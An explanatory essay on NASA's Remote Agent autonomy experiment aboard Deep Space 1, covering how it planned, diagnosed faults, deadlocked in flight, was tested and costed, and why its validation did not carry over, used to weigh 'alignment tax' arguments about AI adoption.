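# Why Validated Spacecraft Autonomy Saw Little Reuse, and What That Implies for Safety-Tax Arguments

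## How spacecraft are commanded, and what a safety tax is

Spacecraft autonomy is onboard software that chooses actions to reach a goal without a person approving each one. In May 1999, NASA tested an ambitious version called Remote Agent, which planned and ran part of the work of the probe Deep Space 1 and met every objective of its test. No later science mission adopted the entire program. Chad Frost of NASA's Ames Research Center recalled in *Challenges and Opportunities for Autonomous Systems in Space* (2011), a chapter written for a 2010 engineering symposium, that people in the field had expected the autonomy of Deep Space 1 to "soon be pervasive". Adoption had instead been slow. Failures in flight cannot explain this, since by Frost's account the autonomous systems that missions did use, as experiments or in regular service, had worked.

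The episode is relevant to the argument that developers will be tempted to build unsafe AI systems if safe ones cost much more. Space agencies have worked under expensive safety requirements for decades, and their response to a well-tested but unfamiliar piece of software is documented. Understanding that response requires some knowledge of how people ordinarily run a spacecraft.

### The command cycle

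A spacecraft far from Earth usually works through a command sequence, a timed list of instructions that people write and check on the ground and then send up by radio. *Chapter 15* of NASA's online primer on spaceflight, which covers interplanetary cruise, describes the process. Engineers responsible for the craft's subsystems and scientists responsible for its instruments submit the commands they want, each with a time. A sequencing team sorts these into one list, which typically covers a week, a month or more. The flight team debates what to keep, checks the list against the mission's flight rules (standing limits, such as never letting two given activities overlap) and runs it in simulation before sending it. The spacecraft's central computer reserves part of its memory for such lists, according to another part of the primer. The flight software, the programs that run on that computer,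 carries out each command at its set time.

The team also lists the events it expects, accounting for signal travel time and the ground antennas' schedule. The controller on duty, whom NASA teams call the Ace, compares the incoming data with this list. If the radio signal disappears, the Ace can use the list to tell whether the craft was due to pass behind a planet or something has gone wrong.

This process is deliberately slow. NASA rates unplanned commands as riskier than planned sequences, because someone may pick the wrong file from a set with similar names or make a mistake while building one in haste. Some projects forbid controllers to type commands straight into the uplink, where a single typing error could harm the mission. For a few critical events, teams have rehearsed on the spacecraft itself. Before Cassini entered orbit around Saturn, it ran a slightly altered copy of the sequence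 for that manoeuvre, with steps such as rocket firings left out.

A list of commands written weeks ahead cannot cover every possible fault, so spacecraft also carry fault protection, which is software that detects trouble and runs prepared responses. The most general response puts the craft into safe mode, a minimal, stable state in which it waits for instructions from Earth. According to NASA's *Fault Protection*, a guideline for designers, this response ends the stored sequence, turns off nonessential equipment, and aims to maintain two-way radio contact. NASA's primer warns that a craft will "more likely than not" enter safe mode or a similar state during cruise, after which people must painstakingly restore normal operations.

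The arrangement works as long as the spacecraft can wait. A radio signal takes between about three and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are, and about four hours to reach Neptune. Voyager 1, the extreme case, reached a distance of one light-day from Earth, or about 25.9 billion kilometres, in mid-November 2026 (Foust, *Light-day journey*, 2026). NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026) reports that on 14 November the team noticed that the craft had stopped sending science and engineering data and was transmitting only a carrier signal.

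Suppose a fault occurs on such a craft at noon on Monday. The first sign of it reaches Earth at noon on Tuesday. If the engineers knew the remedy at once, their command would arrive at noon on Wednesday, and they would learn at noon on Thursday whether it had worked. Distance alone does not force anyone to adopt autonomy, though. Voyager's team can work with this delay because the craft is coasting and little happens to it in a day. NASA has kept it and its twin, Voyager 2, operating for 49 years, and Foust puts the present cost at $5–7 million a year for the pair.

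Control from Earth becomes a problem when events unfold faster than signals can make the round trip. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, 2021), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, contrasts two kinds of mission. A lander with a problem typically stops what it is doing and gives the ground team time to think. A craft flying past a planet or moon cannot stop, and the mission may be lost if nothing responds to a problem within a very short time. The delay can also make a healthy craft miss observations. In one of the study's scenarios, a craft on an imagined mission to Neptune is mapping the moon Triton when a plume comes into view. People on Earth would see the first picture of it some four hours later, and the flyby would be over by the time new commands arrived. On-board software could turn the cameras to the plume immediately and rearrange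 the rest of the mapping around it.

Ground control also costs money. In *Exploration on autopilot*, Stahl (2025) put NASA's spending on operating its science missions in the 2010s at $2.4 billion, and calculated that saving 15% of it would have paid for another small mission. That calculation assumes that the autonomy would have cost nothing to build and check, which is the point in dispute.

### Automation and autonomy

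People use "automation" and "autonomy" loosely, but Frost distinguishes them by who makes the choices. An automated system follows a script, perhaps a sophisticated one, whose choices were all made beforehand. If something happens that the script doesn't cover, the system stops and waits for help. An autonomous system makes choices itself and keeps trying to reach its objective when something unexpected happens. By this test, an ordinary command sequence is automation, and so is a safe-mode response that runs the same prepared steps each time.

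Many machines are only partly autonomous. Frost credits the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, with "marginal autonomy", for example. Its owner sets the goal and the start time. The robot works out the shape of the room and decides when to recharge, but it cannot clean its own brushes or free itself when it gets stuck.

The breadth of autonomy matters as much as its degree. Software may fully control one function and nothing else. Stahl recounts that an on-board algorithm made its own decisions and commanded DART, the NASA craft that struck the asteroid Dimorphos in 2022, throughout the final phase, but only to hit the target. With whole-system autonomy, the software has to decide what the spacecraft does next across all its parts, for instance which observations to give up after a camera resets, or whether to break off a picture because an engine burn is drawing more power than planned. Remote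 Agent had this broader kind of autonomy. Stahl's 2025 statement that every active space mission relied on human control is consistent with DART's autonomy because it concerns the running of whole missions. Whether autonomy "caught on" after 1999 depends a good deal on whether one means control of a single function or of the whole spacecraft.

Remote Agent was also model-based, meaning that it separated a reasoning engine from a domain model. The reasoning engine is general problem-solving code, meant to stay the same from mission to mission. The domain model describes one spacecraft's parts and how they behave, and engineers write it anew for each mission. Frost reasonably hoped that this design would let engineers write less new software each time and check it more rigorously, since they could validate the models of components and reuse that knowledge. Much of the later history depends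 on how far that hope was met.

Autonomy also changes the work on the ground. Castano and colleagues point out that with a command sequence, the team usually has one prediction of what the spacecraft will do, and any departure from it is a warning. An autonomous spacecraft may do many different things that all fit its instructions, so the team has to judge whether what it did was acceptable and work out why the software chose it. The data is often incomplete, because the slow radio link that made autonomy attractive also limits how much the spacecraft can report. Castano and colleagues propose that operators send ranked goals instead of timed commands, after simulating many ways the software might pursue those goals.

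### How new software gets on board

Before a mission accepts such software, its managers want to know how anyone can be sure that it will, in a phrase Frost attributes to them, "work as advertised and avoid unintended behavior". Assurance is the work of producing evidence that it will, through testing, analysis and review. NASA schedules this work into every project. In the primer's account of mission phases, NASA lists a critical design review, a test readiness review and a flight readiness review among the usual reviews. At each one, a team has to show outsiders why it should be allowed to continue.

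Much of the evidence comes from testbeds, which are ground copies or simulations of the spacecraft. For example, the tools that Castano and colleagues designed run a stand-in for the on-board planner on the ground, so operators can see whether their goals lead it to break a constraint. Spacecraft software depends on such substitutes more than most software does. A carmaker can try a self-driving car on a closed track, but Stahl expects engineers will have to test future spacecraft AI almost entirely in simulation.

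A testbed reproduces only the conditions its builders thought to include, so reviewers give extra weight to evidence from flight. A technology demonstration is a flight meant to show that a new technology works in space. NASA launched one, Deep Space 1, in 1998 to test 12 technologies, including Remote Agent. The mission was part of a programme to validate new equipment and methods so that later missions could use them with less risk.

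A successful flight adds to a technology's flight heritage, the record of earlier use in space that reviewers count in a design's favour. For example, some Mars rover software uses wide-angle images to select targets to photograph in detail. According to Stahl, every NASA rover on Mars since Opportunity has used such a system, so a team proposing it for the next rover can cite years of service. New software cannot build flight heritage until a mission agrees to carry it. Frost recommended first flying autonomous software as a secondary objective on other people's missions, but observed in 2010 that there was no longer a long-term strategy for doing so.

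A recurring idea in Frost's chapter is that everything on a spacecraft, software included, must bring enough benefit to justify including it. This is hard to show for autonomy because a project can estimate fairly well what extra code and testing will cost, but the benefit (a fault survived, or a smaller operations team years later) is much harder to quantify.

### The safety tax

AI safety researchers call a cost of this sort a safety tax, or alignment tax, meaning the extra cost, delay or lost performance of a safe system compared with an unsafe one. The idea, though not the name, goes back to the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. His *aligning adds time* (2017) argued that a careful project to build an advanced AI that does what people want would need at least 50% more time than a project that cut every corner, or two years more if that was less. Wiktionary's *alignment tax*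 traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* summarises Christiano's two ways of dealing with it: get developers to pay the tax, or reduce it. Both respond to the worry that developers will otherwise avoid it. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) says that "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption." Its concern is that developers would then have an incentive to leave highly capable systems unaligned.

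Spaceflight was part of this argument from the start. Yudkowsky's comparisons included the extra checking given to a space probe that nobody can repair after launch, and NASA projects that produced almost faultless code at a hundred times the usual cost per line. These examples show how large the tax can be, but leave open how people respond when faced with it. The years after Remote Agent provide some evidence on that question.

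Slow adoption of a well-checked system can be read as displacement or as delay. Under displacement, a mission that finds the system too expensive uses a less checked one instead. People who make the safety-tax argument about AI worry about this outcome. Under delay, the mission keeps its existing way of working and does without the new system until someone can check it. People who take this view regard slow adoption as a sign that the requirements are working as intended.

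If displacement was at work in spaceflight, some missions after 1999 should have given the kind of decisions Remote Agent made to other on-board software with less evidence behind it, and we might expect some of those missions to have failed as a result. Delay predicts instead that missions kept using command sequences and safe mode, paid for their ground teams and accepted missed observations, while autonomy arrived late, one function at a time, as each became small or familiar enough to check. Delay does harm too, since failing to photograph a plume is a real loss to science, though a smaller one than losing a spacecraft.

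Both readings fit the fact that few missions reused Remote Agent, so telling them apart requires evidence about what missions flew instead and how thoroughly people had checked it. Both also assume that the cost of assurance put missions off. Some project managers may simply have had no use for an on-board planner. Free testing would not have changed their decisions, so their refusals are poor evidence about any kind of safety tax.

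## Remote Agent on Deep Space 1: what was flown and what the test showed

On Deep Space 1, Remote Agent took over work that a sequencing team normally does on the ground. People gave it goals, and it worked out the commands, sent them to the spacecraft's systems and tried to repair whatever went wrong. Engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, built it from three main programs: a planner, an executive and a fault-diagnosis program called Livingstone. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), the team's own validation report, explains how the three programs worked together.

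### From a goal to a command

The goals were brief. One was to spend an hour each day on orbit determination (working out where the spacecraft is and how it is moving). Another was to fire the ion engine for at most 12 hours. This is an electric engine that pushes very gently for long periods. A small module called the mission manager stored these goals, selected those for the next few days, and passed them to the planner with the executive's forecast of the state the spacecraft would be in.

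In the planner's domain model, orbit determination required pictures of certain asteroids, whose positions against the background stars reveal the spacecraft's own position. The model specified that the planner should get the list of asteroids from AutoNav, a separate navigation program also being tested on Deep Space 1. The planner then added a task to photograph them. The camera had to point at each asteroid during that task, so the planner also added any turns the spacecraft needed, after getting the duration of each from the attitude-control software.

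Each new task could bring further requirements. The ion engine had to be off while the camera took pictures, for example, and while the engine ran, the spacecraft had to hold a constant direction and reserve 2,416 watts for it. The planner kept adding tasks until the plan met every requirement. When it reached a dead end, it undid its latest choice and tried another, a method called backtracking. A finished plan contained 15 to 25 activities for the executive to carry out, and 90 to 134 constraints. The planner took 50 to 90 minutes to produce one on the spacecraft's 20-megahertz processor.

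The executive broke each activity into commands. It turned "take navigation images" into a series of single-snapshot commands and checked throughout that the camera was still on. It treated "camera on" as a state to maintain for a certain period, so if the camera went off partway through, the executive would issue the commands needed to turn it on again. Remote Agent's plans also gave ranges of times instead of the set times in a command sequence, and the executive could wait for an event before issuing the next command.

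Livingstone received a copy of each command and the sensor readings that followed. Its domain model listed the possible modes of each component. A switch's modes, for instance, included on, off, stuck on and stuck off. The model left out most numbers. It might include whether current should be flowing through a part, but not exactly how much. Livingstone predicted what the sensors should show from the spacecraft's last known state and the latest command. If the readings disagreed, it searched for the most likely combination of modes that would explain them. Most components also had an "unknown" mode, so Livingstone could conclude that a part had failed in a way the designers had not foreseen.

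### Repair first, then a new plan

If the executive commands the camera on but the sensors do not show that it is on, the switch may have failed or a sensor may be wrong. Livingstone selects the most likely explanation, and the executive requests a remedy. Livingstone then looks for the easiest way to restore what the task needs, such as repeating the command or resetting a device, and returns the first step. The executive carries out that step, Livingstone checks the result, and they repeat this process until the camera works. The imaging task stays in progress throughout if the plan has left enough spare time.

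If every remedy fails, Livingstone reports that the camera is unusable. The executive discards the rest of the plan, puts the spacecraft into a standby state and requests a new plan from the planner that achieves as much as possible without the camera.

Some repairs could disturb another part of the spacecraft. On Deep Space 1, the mechanism that steered the ion engine and the one that turned the solar panels communicated through the same electronics board. Switching the board off and on might restore contact with the engine's mechanism, but it would also interrupt control of the panels. Remote Agent therefore had to check a repair against everything else the plan required at that moment.

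Bernard and colleagues wrote that spacecraft usually relied on safe mode because keeping them operating despite faults was expensive. Engineers had to analyse in advance how a spacecraft could keep going, and they did so only for events such as Cassini's arrival at Saturn. The researchers hoped that Remote Agent would make continued operation affordable during routine periods too.

Remote Agent sent its commands through the existing flight software rather than replacing it, and a gateway program handled every message between the two. Controllers could choose how much to delegate. They could use the executive to run something close to an ordinary command sequence, make a plan on the ground and send it up for the executive to carry out, or leave the planning to the spacecraft.

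### From flight software to experiment

The Remote Agent team had expected a larger role. In May 1995, spacecraft engineers and AI researchers began a six-month project to build a prototype. It succeeded, and in December 1995 the team joined the Deep Space 1 flight software team. Their software was to help run the mission, and they gathered the knowledge needed to model both the cruise and the asteroid encounter.

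In March 1997 the project overhauled its autonomy software and adopted the flight software of Mars Pathfinder, a lander then on its way to Mars. Remote Agent became an experiment that would run for at most six days during cruise. This was the first time a mission decided against using Remote Agent as its main control software. The replacement was conventional software already in flight, not a less-tested planner.

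The mission's success criteria show how much less central Remote Agent had become. *Results from the Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Mission* (Rayman, Varghese and colleagues, 2000) reports that the project had to demonstrate five named technologies, including AutoNav, plus any three from a list of six. Remote Agent was one of the six, so the mission could count as a complete success without it. The project also told the Remote Agent team to minimise its contact with the flight team. After agreeing on the gateway program in late 1997, the two teams had little contact until February 1999, three months before the test. Remote Agent was not on board at launch in October 1998, and controllers sent it up by radio later.

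The experiment then shrank further. The team had prepared a 12-hour scenario to build confidence, in which the executive would carry out a plan made on the ground without using the ion engine, and a full six-day test. In March 1999, the project decided that Remote Agent should not switch the camera off after each use, because doing so would affect the camera's temperature. It also limited thrusting to about 12 hours, so that the spacecraft would stay on course for an asteroid flyby in July. The six-day scenario switched the camera off after each use and included about four days of thrust, so the team replaced it with a two-day version.

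On 6 May, before Remote Agent had started, a problem sent Deep Space 1 into safe mode. Recovery took about a week, and the project took another week to prepare for the flyby, leaving one of the three weeks set aside for the experiment. To save time, the managers let the team skip the 12-hour scenario and go straight to the two-day test. Bernard and colleagues saw this as strong evidence of the project's confidence in their software. The risk was also small, because a single command from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection could shut Remote Agent down. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues acknowledge in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that this tight control was important in persuading the project that controllers could easily take the spacecraft back.

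### The first run

At 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, 17 May, the team received confirmation that the two-day scenario had begun. The spacecraft was about 120 million kilometres away, and a radio signal took more than 13 minutes to make the round trip.

The first surprise came while the planner was still working. It was backtracking far more than it had in a ground run the day before, under what the team believed were the same conditions. The team could see this on a graph of depth in the plan against the number of options tried, which is a diagonal line when each choice leads straight to the next. The planner still produced a correct plan. The engineers later found that the asteroid file on the spacecraft differed from the one on the testbed, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem.

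Bernard and colleagues regard this episode as a success for the planner, and it did show that the planner could handle a last-minute change in its goals. But its developers could not tell at first whether its unfamiliar behaviour was a fault, and they described their unease as "a surprising mirror of the objections of the critics of autonomy".

Next, the team simulated a fault. Remote Agent planned to turn the camera off after taking pictures, but the team fed the software false readings that the switch was stuck on. Remote Agent tried several times to turn the camera off, then made a new plan that allowed for the extra power the camera would use. Because the simulated fault lasted for the whole scenario, it also prevented Remote Agent from turning off the camera, which the project wanted left on.

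Under the new plan, Remote Agent turned the spacecraft towards each asteroid, took the pictures and started the ion engine. The team estimated that the test had now met about 70% of its objectives.

Around 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team realised that Remote Agent had not shut the engine off on schedule. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan, although the rest of Remote Agent and the spacecraft were healthy. *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* (1999), a public diary by the mission's chief engineer, reports that the operators avoided anything that might destroy evidence. They sent commands to find out what state the software was in. Ron Garret, who worked on the project, recalled in *Lisping at JPL* (2002) that an interactive prompt running on the spacecraft was invaluable for this. The team ended the experiment late that afternoon. A back-up command, which Remote Agent had issued when it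 turned the ion engine on, shut the engine down.

### The deadlock

The executive ran several threads, which are streams of instructions that take turns on the processor. Two of them depended on signals from each other. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, reconstructed what went wrong between them:

1. The first thread checked whether a new signal had arrived since it last looked. None had, so it was due to go to sleep until the next one.
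2. Before it went to sleep, the second thread sent a signal.
3. The first thread had already made its check, so it went to sleep anyway and missed the signal.
4. The second thread waited for a reply, which the first could send only after waking up.

Each thread was now waiting for the other, which programmers call a deadlock. Programmers usually prevent it by making the check and the sleep a single step that nothing can interrupt, but they had left out that protection here. The error caused harm only if a signal arrived in the brief gap between the two steps, which had not happened in thousands of runs on the ground.

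JPL's press release *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) credits Remote Agent with providing all the clues to the problem and, more generally, with diagnosing its own faults. The first claim is partly fair, since the software's detailed reports let the engineers quickly rule out several explanations, but people found the error. Livingstone's models covered hardware such as switches, valves and sensors, but not the executive's own threads. Remote Agent also could not recover by making a new plan, because the component that would have requested one had stopped.

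### A new scenario, but no patch

By late Tuesday afternoon, the team had identified the cause, and they quickly wrote a patch. Over about ten hours that night, they designed a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining objectives and tested it with the patch on a testbed. On Wednesday the project accepted the scenario but refused to send the patch, because the team had not tested the patch enough. The managers judged the deadlock very unlikely to recur within six hours, and the team prepared a procedure for meeting most of the objectives even if it did.

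Garret's recollection that the team was able to "debug and fix" the error during the flight is therefore misleading. The fix existed on the ground, but the spacecraft flew the second test with the error still in place. Within three days of the failure, the project trusted Remote Agent to pursue a new set of goals using code that had been through months of testing, but it would not accept a small change to that code, even to remove a known error.

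Working with goals made the redesign faster. In JPL's press release, Pandu Nayak, deputy manager of Remote Agent's development at Ames, said a ground team would have needed days to come up with a new plan. People still had to design and test the scenario, so the time saved was in writing the detailed commands.

The second run, on Friday, 21 May, included three more simulated faults. When an electronics unit appeared to have failed, Remote Agent restored it by reactivating it. When a sensor gave a false reading, Remote Agent correctly identified the fault as being in the sensor rather than in the device it was monitoring. The last fault was a small steering thruster that seemed to be stuck closed. In the team's design for this test, Livingstone could infer from an error in the spacecraft's orientation that one of two valves had stuck, but not which one. Changing to another control mode would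 solve the problem in either case.

An unplanned fault then occurred. As Remote Agent prepared to start the ion engine, a message confirming one of the steps was lost between the flight software and the gateway program. Remote Agent's estimate of the engine's state was now wrong. It stopped sending commands to the engine but continued with the rest of its plan. The team had known that lost messages could cause trouble. Resending the readings at regular intervals would have prevented the problem, but they had considered that beyond the scope of the experiment. When Bernard and colleagues wrote their report, they still did not know why the message had been lost.

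Thrusting was the only planned activity that Remote Agent missed on Friday, according to Rayman. It had already started the engine on Monday, so the team did not need a second demonstration and declared that Remote Agent had met 100% of its objectives.

### How long Remote Agent was in control

Accounts of the test give totals from about 35 hours to three days, mostly because they count different things.

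| What is counted | 17–18 May | 21 May | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment running, from the power-on log in Bernard and colleagues | 38 hours | 6¼ hours | 44¼ hours |
| Remote Agent in control, according to JPL | 29 hours | 6 hours | 35 hours |
| Time until the team noticed the deadlock, plus the second run | about 20 hours | about 6 hours | about 26 hours |

In the log, the first run starts several hours before the team received confirmation that the scenario had begun, and ends a few hours after JPL's 29 hours were up. The extra time was probably spent preparing the software and shutting it down. Rayman's diary confirms that the run ended on Tuesday 18 May. The log mislabels that date as a Wednesday, which could suggest that the run lasted a day longer.

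*Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (Chien, 2022) gives a figure of "approximately 48 hours", which is close to the log's total and matches the planned length of the first run. According to the summary of a recorded talk, *The Remote Agent Experiment* (Garret, 2012), Remote Agent had control for three days, but this is true only in the sense that it ran on three different dates. The best estimate of its time in control is 35 hours, and the executive was stuck for at least nine of them.

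### What "100% of validation objectives" meant

The team and the project had agreed on 13 objectives, with five for the planner, five for the executive and three for Livingstone. For example, the planner had to make a plan on board and make another after a failure, the executive had to recognise when a plan had failed, and Livingstone had to detect a fault and recommend a recovery. Each objective was an ability to demonstrate, and none required Remote Agent to run for a given time or to succeed in a given share of attempts. The two runs together could therefore meet 100% of the objectives even though the first ended in deadlock and the second never fired the engine.

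This was a reasonable standard for a technology demonstration. Rayman and colleagues explain that even losing the spacecraft could have counted as a useful result if engineers learned the cause. By that measure, finding the deadlock was part of the experiment's success. But the score is weak evidence of how reliable Remote Agent would have been on a mission that depended on it.

Rayman and colleagues also call the test "a restricted case". Remote Agent commanded only some of the spacecraft's systems, mainly the ion engine, the camera and the pointing controls, and left the rest to the ordinary flight software. It ran during a quiet part of the cruise, on tasks the spacecraft could already perform without it. JPL reported at the time that the ion engine had run for more than 73 days by the first day of the test, mostly under AutoNav's control. The experiment showed that Remote Agent could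 do this work, but did not compare the cost or quality of the results with what the mission was already getting, which a manager deciding whether to adopt it would have wanted to know.

All four hardware faults were simulated. Livingstone still had to work out what the false readings meant, which tested its reasoning. But the team had chosen the faults in advance and made the readings consistent with them, whereas a real failure may produce incomplete or hard-to-interpret evidence. The two real problems during the test were both in software. One stopped the executive. The other left Remote Agent with incorrect information about the engine, and although it could carry on, Bernard and colleagues describe the harmless outcome as fortunate.

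Conventional fault protection also backed up Remote Agent throughout the experiment. The team set Remote Agent to react to faults slightly sooner than fault protection did. If it failed to solve a problem quickly enough, fault protection would shut it down and take over. This made the experiment much safer for the mission, but it also meant the test didn't show how the spacecraft would fare with Remote Agent alone.

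The test also could not show that the planner would help in a fast flyby, where the case for autonomy is strongest, because the planner was too slow when a new plan was needed within seconds or a few minutes. Bernard and colleagues thought the executive and Livingstone were better suited to such events. They also expected the effort of extending Remote Agent to a whole spacecraft to grow only in proportion to the number of systems, but the flight did not test this.

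A short trial is particularly weak evidence for autonomy software. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) point out in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* that autonomy is difficult to assess because it has to behave properly in a wide range of circumstances that nobody can fully define beforehand. Two runs in one week of cruise covered very few of those circumstances. The flight did establish that a planner, an executive and a diagnosis program could work together on a real spacecraft, within the limits of its small computer. Rayman and colleagues presented the test as preparation for more ambitious experiments on later flights.

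## What it took to check the software, and why the checking did not carry over

A later mission using Remote Agent would have had to repeat much of the checking. Most of the team's tests concerned the Deep Space 1 domain model, which would have been wrong for any other spacecraft. The team had intended to reuse the reasoning engines unchanged, but was rewriting them within a year of the flight. The test, error and cost records that Bernard and colleagues published indicate how much work a second mission would have faced.

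### Thousands of simple tests and a few realistic ones

The team could not test every way Remote Agent might respond, so they tested variations on the scenario they expected to fly, such as different goals, faults at different times and unusual responses from the flight software.

The team had six kinds of testbed. The simplest were Unix workstations and computers called Babybeds. Both used a rough simulation of the spacecraft that could skip through quiet hours, so a six-day scenario took less than an hour. The more realistic testbeds ran the actual flight software, two of them on spare flight hardware. They worked only in real time, and other engineers on the project needed them too. On one of them, the Hotbench, the team could run only ten tests in four weeks.

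| Testbed | Realism | Tests | Releases tested | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unix workstations (planner only) | Lowest | 269 | 6 | 1,614 |
| Babybeds | Very low | Over 300 | 6 | Over 1,800 |
| Papabed | Medium | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Hotbench | High | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Deep Space 1 testbed | High | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Fewer than one run in a hundred took place on the three better testbeds. The team defended this balance on the reasonable ground that Remote Agent sent commands and received readings through the same interface everywhere, so if Livingstone made the right diagnosis from a set of readings on a Babybed, it should make the same diagnosis on the spacecraft. The argument is weaker for anything that depends on timing or on details of the flight software. New problems with the executive's models usually appeared when the team moved to a more realistic testbed, and the deadlock in flight was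 a timing problem.

Four engineers working half-time spent six months on the formal test programme, about one person-year in total, designing the tests, running them, studying the results and building the tools. A full set of Babybed tests ran largely unattended in about a week, but people needed much longer to interpret the results. Chien describes software that gave them some help with the planner by checking its plans against a logical specification and the mission's flight rules.

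An operational mission would probably have needed more checking than this. Havelund and colleagues point out that Remote Agent did not have to meet the testing standards for flight software because it flew as an experiment.

### What the tests found and missed

Between April 1997 and April 1999, developers and testers filed 580 problem reports. The planner accounted for 233, the executive for 100 and Livingstone for 85. The other 162 mostly concerned the system as a whole, the simulator and the links between programs. Some reports were change requests or reminders to check something, so 580 is not a count of errors.

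Ninety-one of the reports came in the last four months, partly because the team had only recently begun running Remote Agent with the real flight software. Many of these concerned the planner. In most cases it followed its rules correctly but ran out of time before finding a plan. This could easily have happened in flight after a fault, leaving the spacecraft on standby until it had a new plan.

The formal tests had missed these failures for several reasons. Testers had assumed that turns would take the spacecraft at most 20 minutes, but some took over an hour. The switch from a six-day scenario to a two-day one had also removed the spare time between activities, so the planner had to backtrack more often. And the program that generated the tests did not account for how quantities in the domain model were connected.

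One failure depended on three quantities at once: how long the ion engine took to start, how long the spacecraft needed to turn to the first asteroid, and how soon the next session of navigation pictures was due. The generated tests were pairwise. Pairwise testing covers every combination of values for any two quantities, which takes far fewer tests than covering every combination of all of them. In a simplified version with two values for each quantity, four tests are enough:

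| Test | Engine start | Turn | Next picture session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quick | Short | Far off |
| 2 | Quick | Long | Soon |
| 3 | Slow | Short | Soon |
| 4 | Slow | Long | Far off |

Every pair of values appears somewhere in the table, such as a slow start with a long turn, or a long turn with an early session. But no test combines all three, so a planner that failed only on that combination would pass all four tests. The real quantities could take any value within a range, and an equation relating them determined which cases caused trouble. Engineers who knew the equation could have aimed tests at those cases, but pairwise tests would find them only by luck.

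### Testing 172,800 possible replanning times

By the time these problems appeared, the team could not rebuild the whole test suite around the two-day scenario, so it concentrated on whether the planner would find a new plan whenever a fault required one. A fault could require a new plan at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two days.

The engineers first designed the scenario to avoid the combinations of constraints they knew caused trouble. Then they used their knowledge of the model to identify 25 boundary times at which the structure of the plan would change. For example, a plan might have to include a picture session only if it was made before the session. Between two boundaries the structure should stay the same, so a few tests can cover thousands of possible times. The team ran 88 tests at, near or between the boundaries.

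These tests exposed two new bugs. The team also estimated from the results that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of the possible times, or 14 minutes out of the two days. The team accepted that risk and prepared procedures for continuing the experiment if the planner failed.

This was efficient, since the 88 tests covered a range about 2,000 times as large (Bernard and colleagues give the factor as more than 10,000, which seems to be a mistake). But the method works only if the engineers have found every boundary, and they did this by hand. They also varied only the time of replanning, in a single scenario. Another spacecraft would have different boundaries, and someone who knew its model equally well would have to find them. Bernard and colleagues believed that software could eventually do this, but when they wrote their report, engineers still had to do it by hand.

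### Why the team left known bugs in place

Until the end of 1998, the team looked for bugs to fix. From January 1999, anyone who wanted to fix one had to persuade a board of senior team members, who examined the exact lines of code involved. The Deep Space 1 project later added its own board.

The team's board received 66 requests and refused 18. It became stricter as the flight approached, refusing eight of the last 20 requests and six of the last ten. Each fix altered a program that had already been through several rounds of tests, and there was no longer time to repeat them all, especially on the better testbeds. The board could either approve a fix with little evidence that the corrected program worked as a whole, or keep the tested program and avoid the circumstances that triggered the bug. It often chose the second, as the project did in May when it declined to send up the patch for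 the deadlock.

This approach was sensible for a single flight. A second mission could not have relied on it, because that mission would have needed a great many changes to use Remote Agent at all.

### What the $8 million paid for

Remote Agent cost $8 million over three phases. The 1995 prototype cost $500,000. The work from December 1995 to March 1997, when Remote Agent was to be part of Deep Space 1's main software, cost $4.5 million. Preparing and running the experiment, from April 1997 to June 1999, cost $3 million.

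Much of the $8 million went to inventing the software rather than checking it, since the team developed all three engines while it was part of the flight software team. The last phase included most of the formal testing, but also new code, integration and management. Bernard and colleagues broke this phase down by staff time because Ames and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory kept their accounts differently. Development took most of the staff time at first, and testing and integration took most of it near the end. The formal checking therefore probably cost less than $3 million.

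The total also does not show what a second mission would have cost. That mission could have skipped much of the invention, but would have needed its own models, tests and integration work.

### Why the evidence did not transfer

Bernard and colleagues advised future missions that they could use the engines as they were and would need only new domain models, but this still left a lot of work. Engineers would have to collect all the flight rules of the new spacecraft and express them in the planner's modelling language. They would also have to write new search heuristics, because these depend on the model. The heuristics steer the planner towards promising choices so that it finishes in time, and many of the late planner failures had been failures to do so.

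All of this would need new tests. Shortening the scenario had undermined some of the evidence about the planner even though the spacecraft stayed the same, and a different spacecraft would have changed far more. Small changes to a model also needed laborious checks, because its parts could rest on conflicting, unwritten assumptions. There was no method for describing how Remote Agent would behave in new situations, so the team could not specify the limits within which it was sure to act correctly. A later project would have had no firm way to tell whether its mission fell within those limits.

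Some parts of the models could have carried over. Livingstone used a single description of a switch for all 12 switches it tracked, and another spacecraft with similar switches could presumably have used it. The models also needed little revision as the team learned more about the hardware, because they left out most of its detail. Both would have made a new model less work to write, though engineers would still have had to test how its parts worked together.

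The engines were the main hope for reuse, but the team soon began rewriting the version that flew. That version was in Lisp, a programming language popular in AI research, while the rest of the flight software was in C. Making Lisp run on the spacecraft took considerable effort. Engineers stripped out unneeded parts to fit the program into 32 megabytes of memory and changed how Lisp shared the processor among threads. The two languages also arranged data differently in memory, which caused many early problems. By February 2000, the team was testing C++ versions of the planner and Livingstone and expected to have the executive in C by the end of the year.

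The rewrite made sense for missions that programmed in C, but it weakened the evidence from the flight, which had tested the design but not the new code. Mathematical results about the algorithms still applied, such as the guarantee that Livingstone's search method would cover every possibility in its model. But such a result cannot rule out a programming error in the new version or show that the model is right. The old test scenarios were still useful for comparing the new engines with the old ones, but someone had to run them again.

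### Spreading the cost over many missions

In 1997 David Lehman, the project manager of Deep Space 1, asked the team how it would handle testing, since flight software was already hard to test and adding Remote Agent should make it harder. After the flight, Bernard and colleagues answered that missions should verify Remote Agent's software engines thoroughly, because many missions could share the expense. They conceded that testing became harder as the number of possible interactions grew, and that Remote Agent did not remove this problem.

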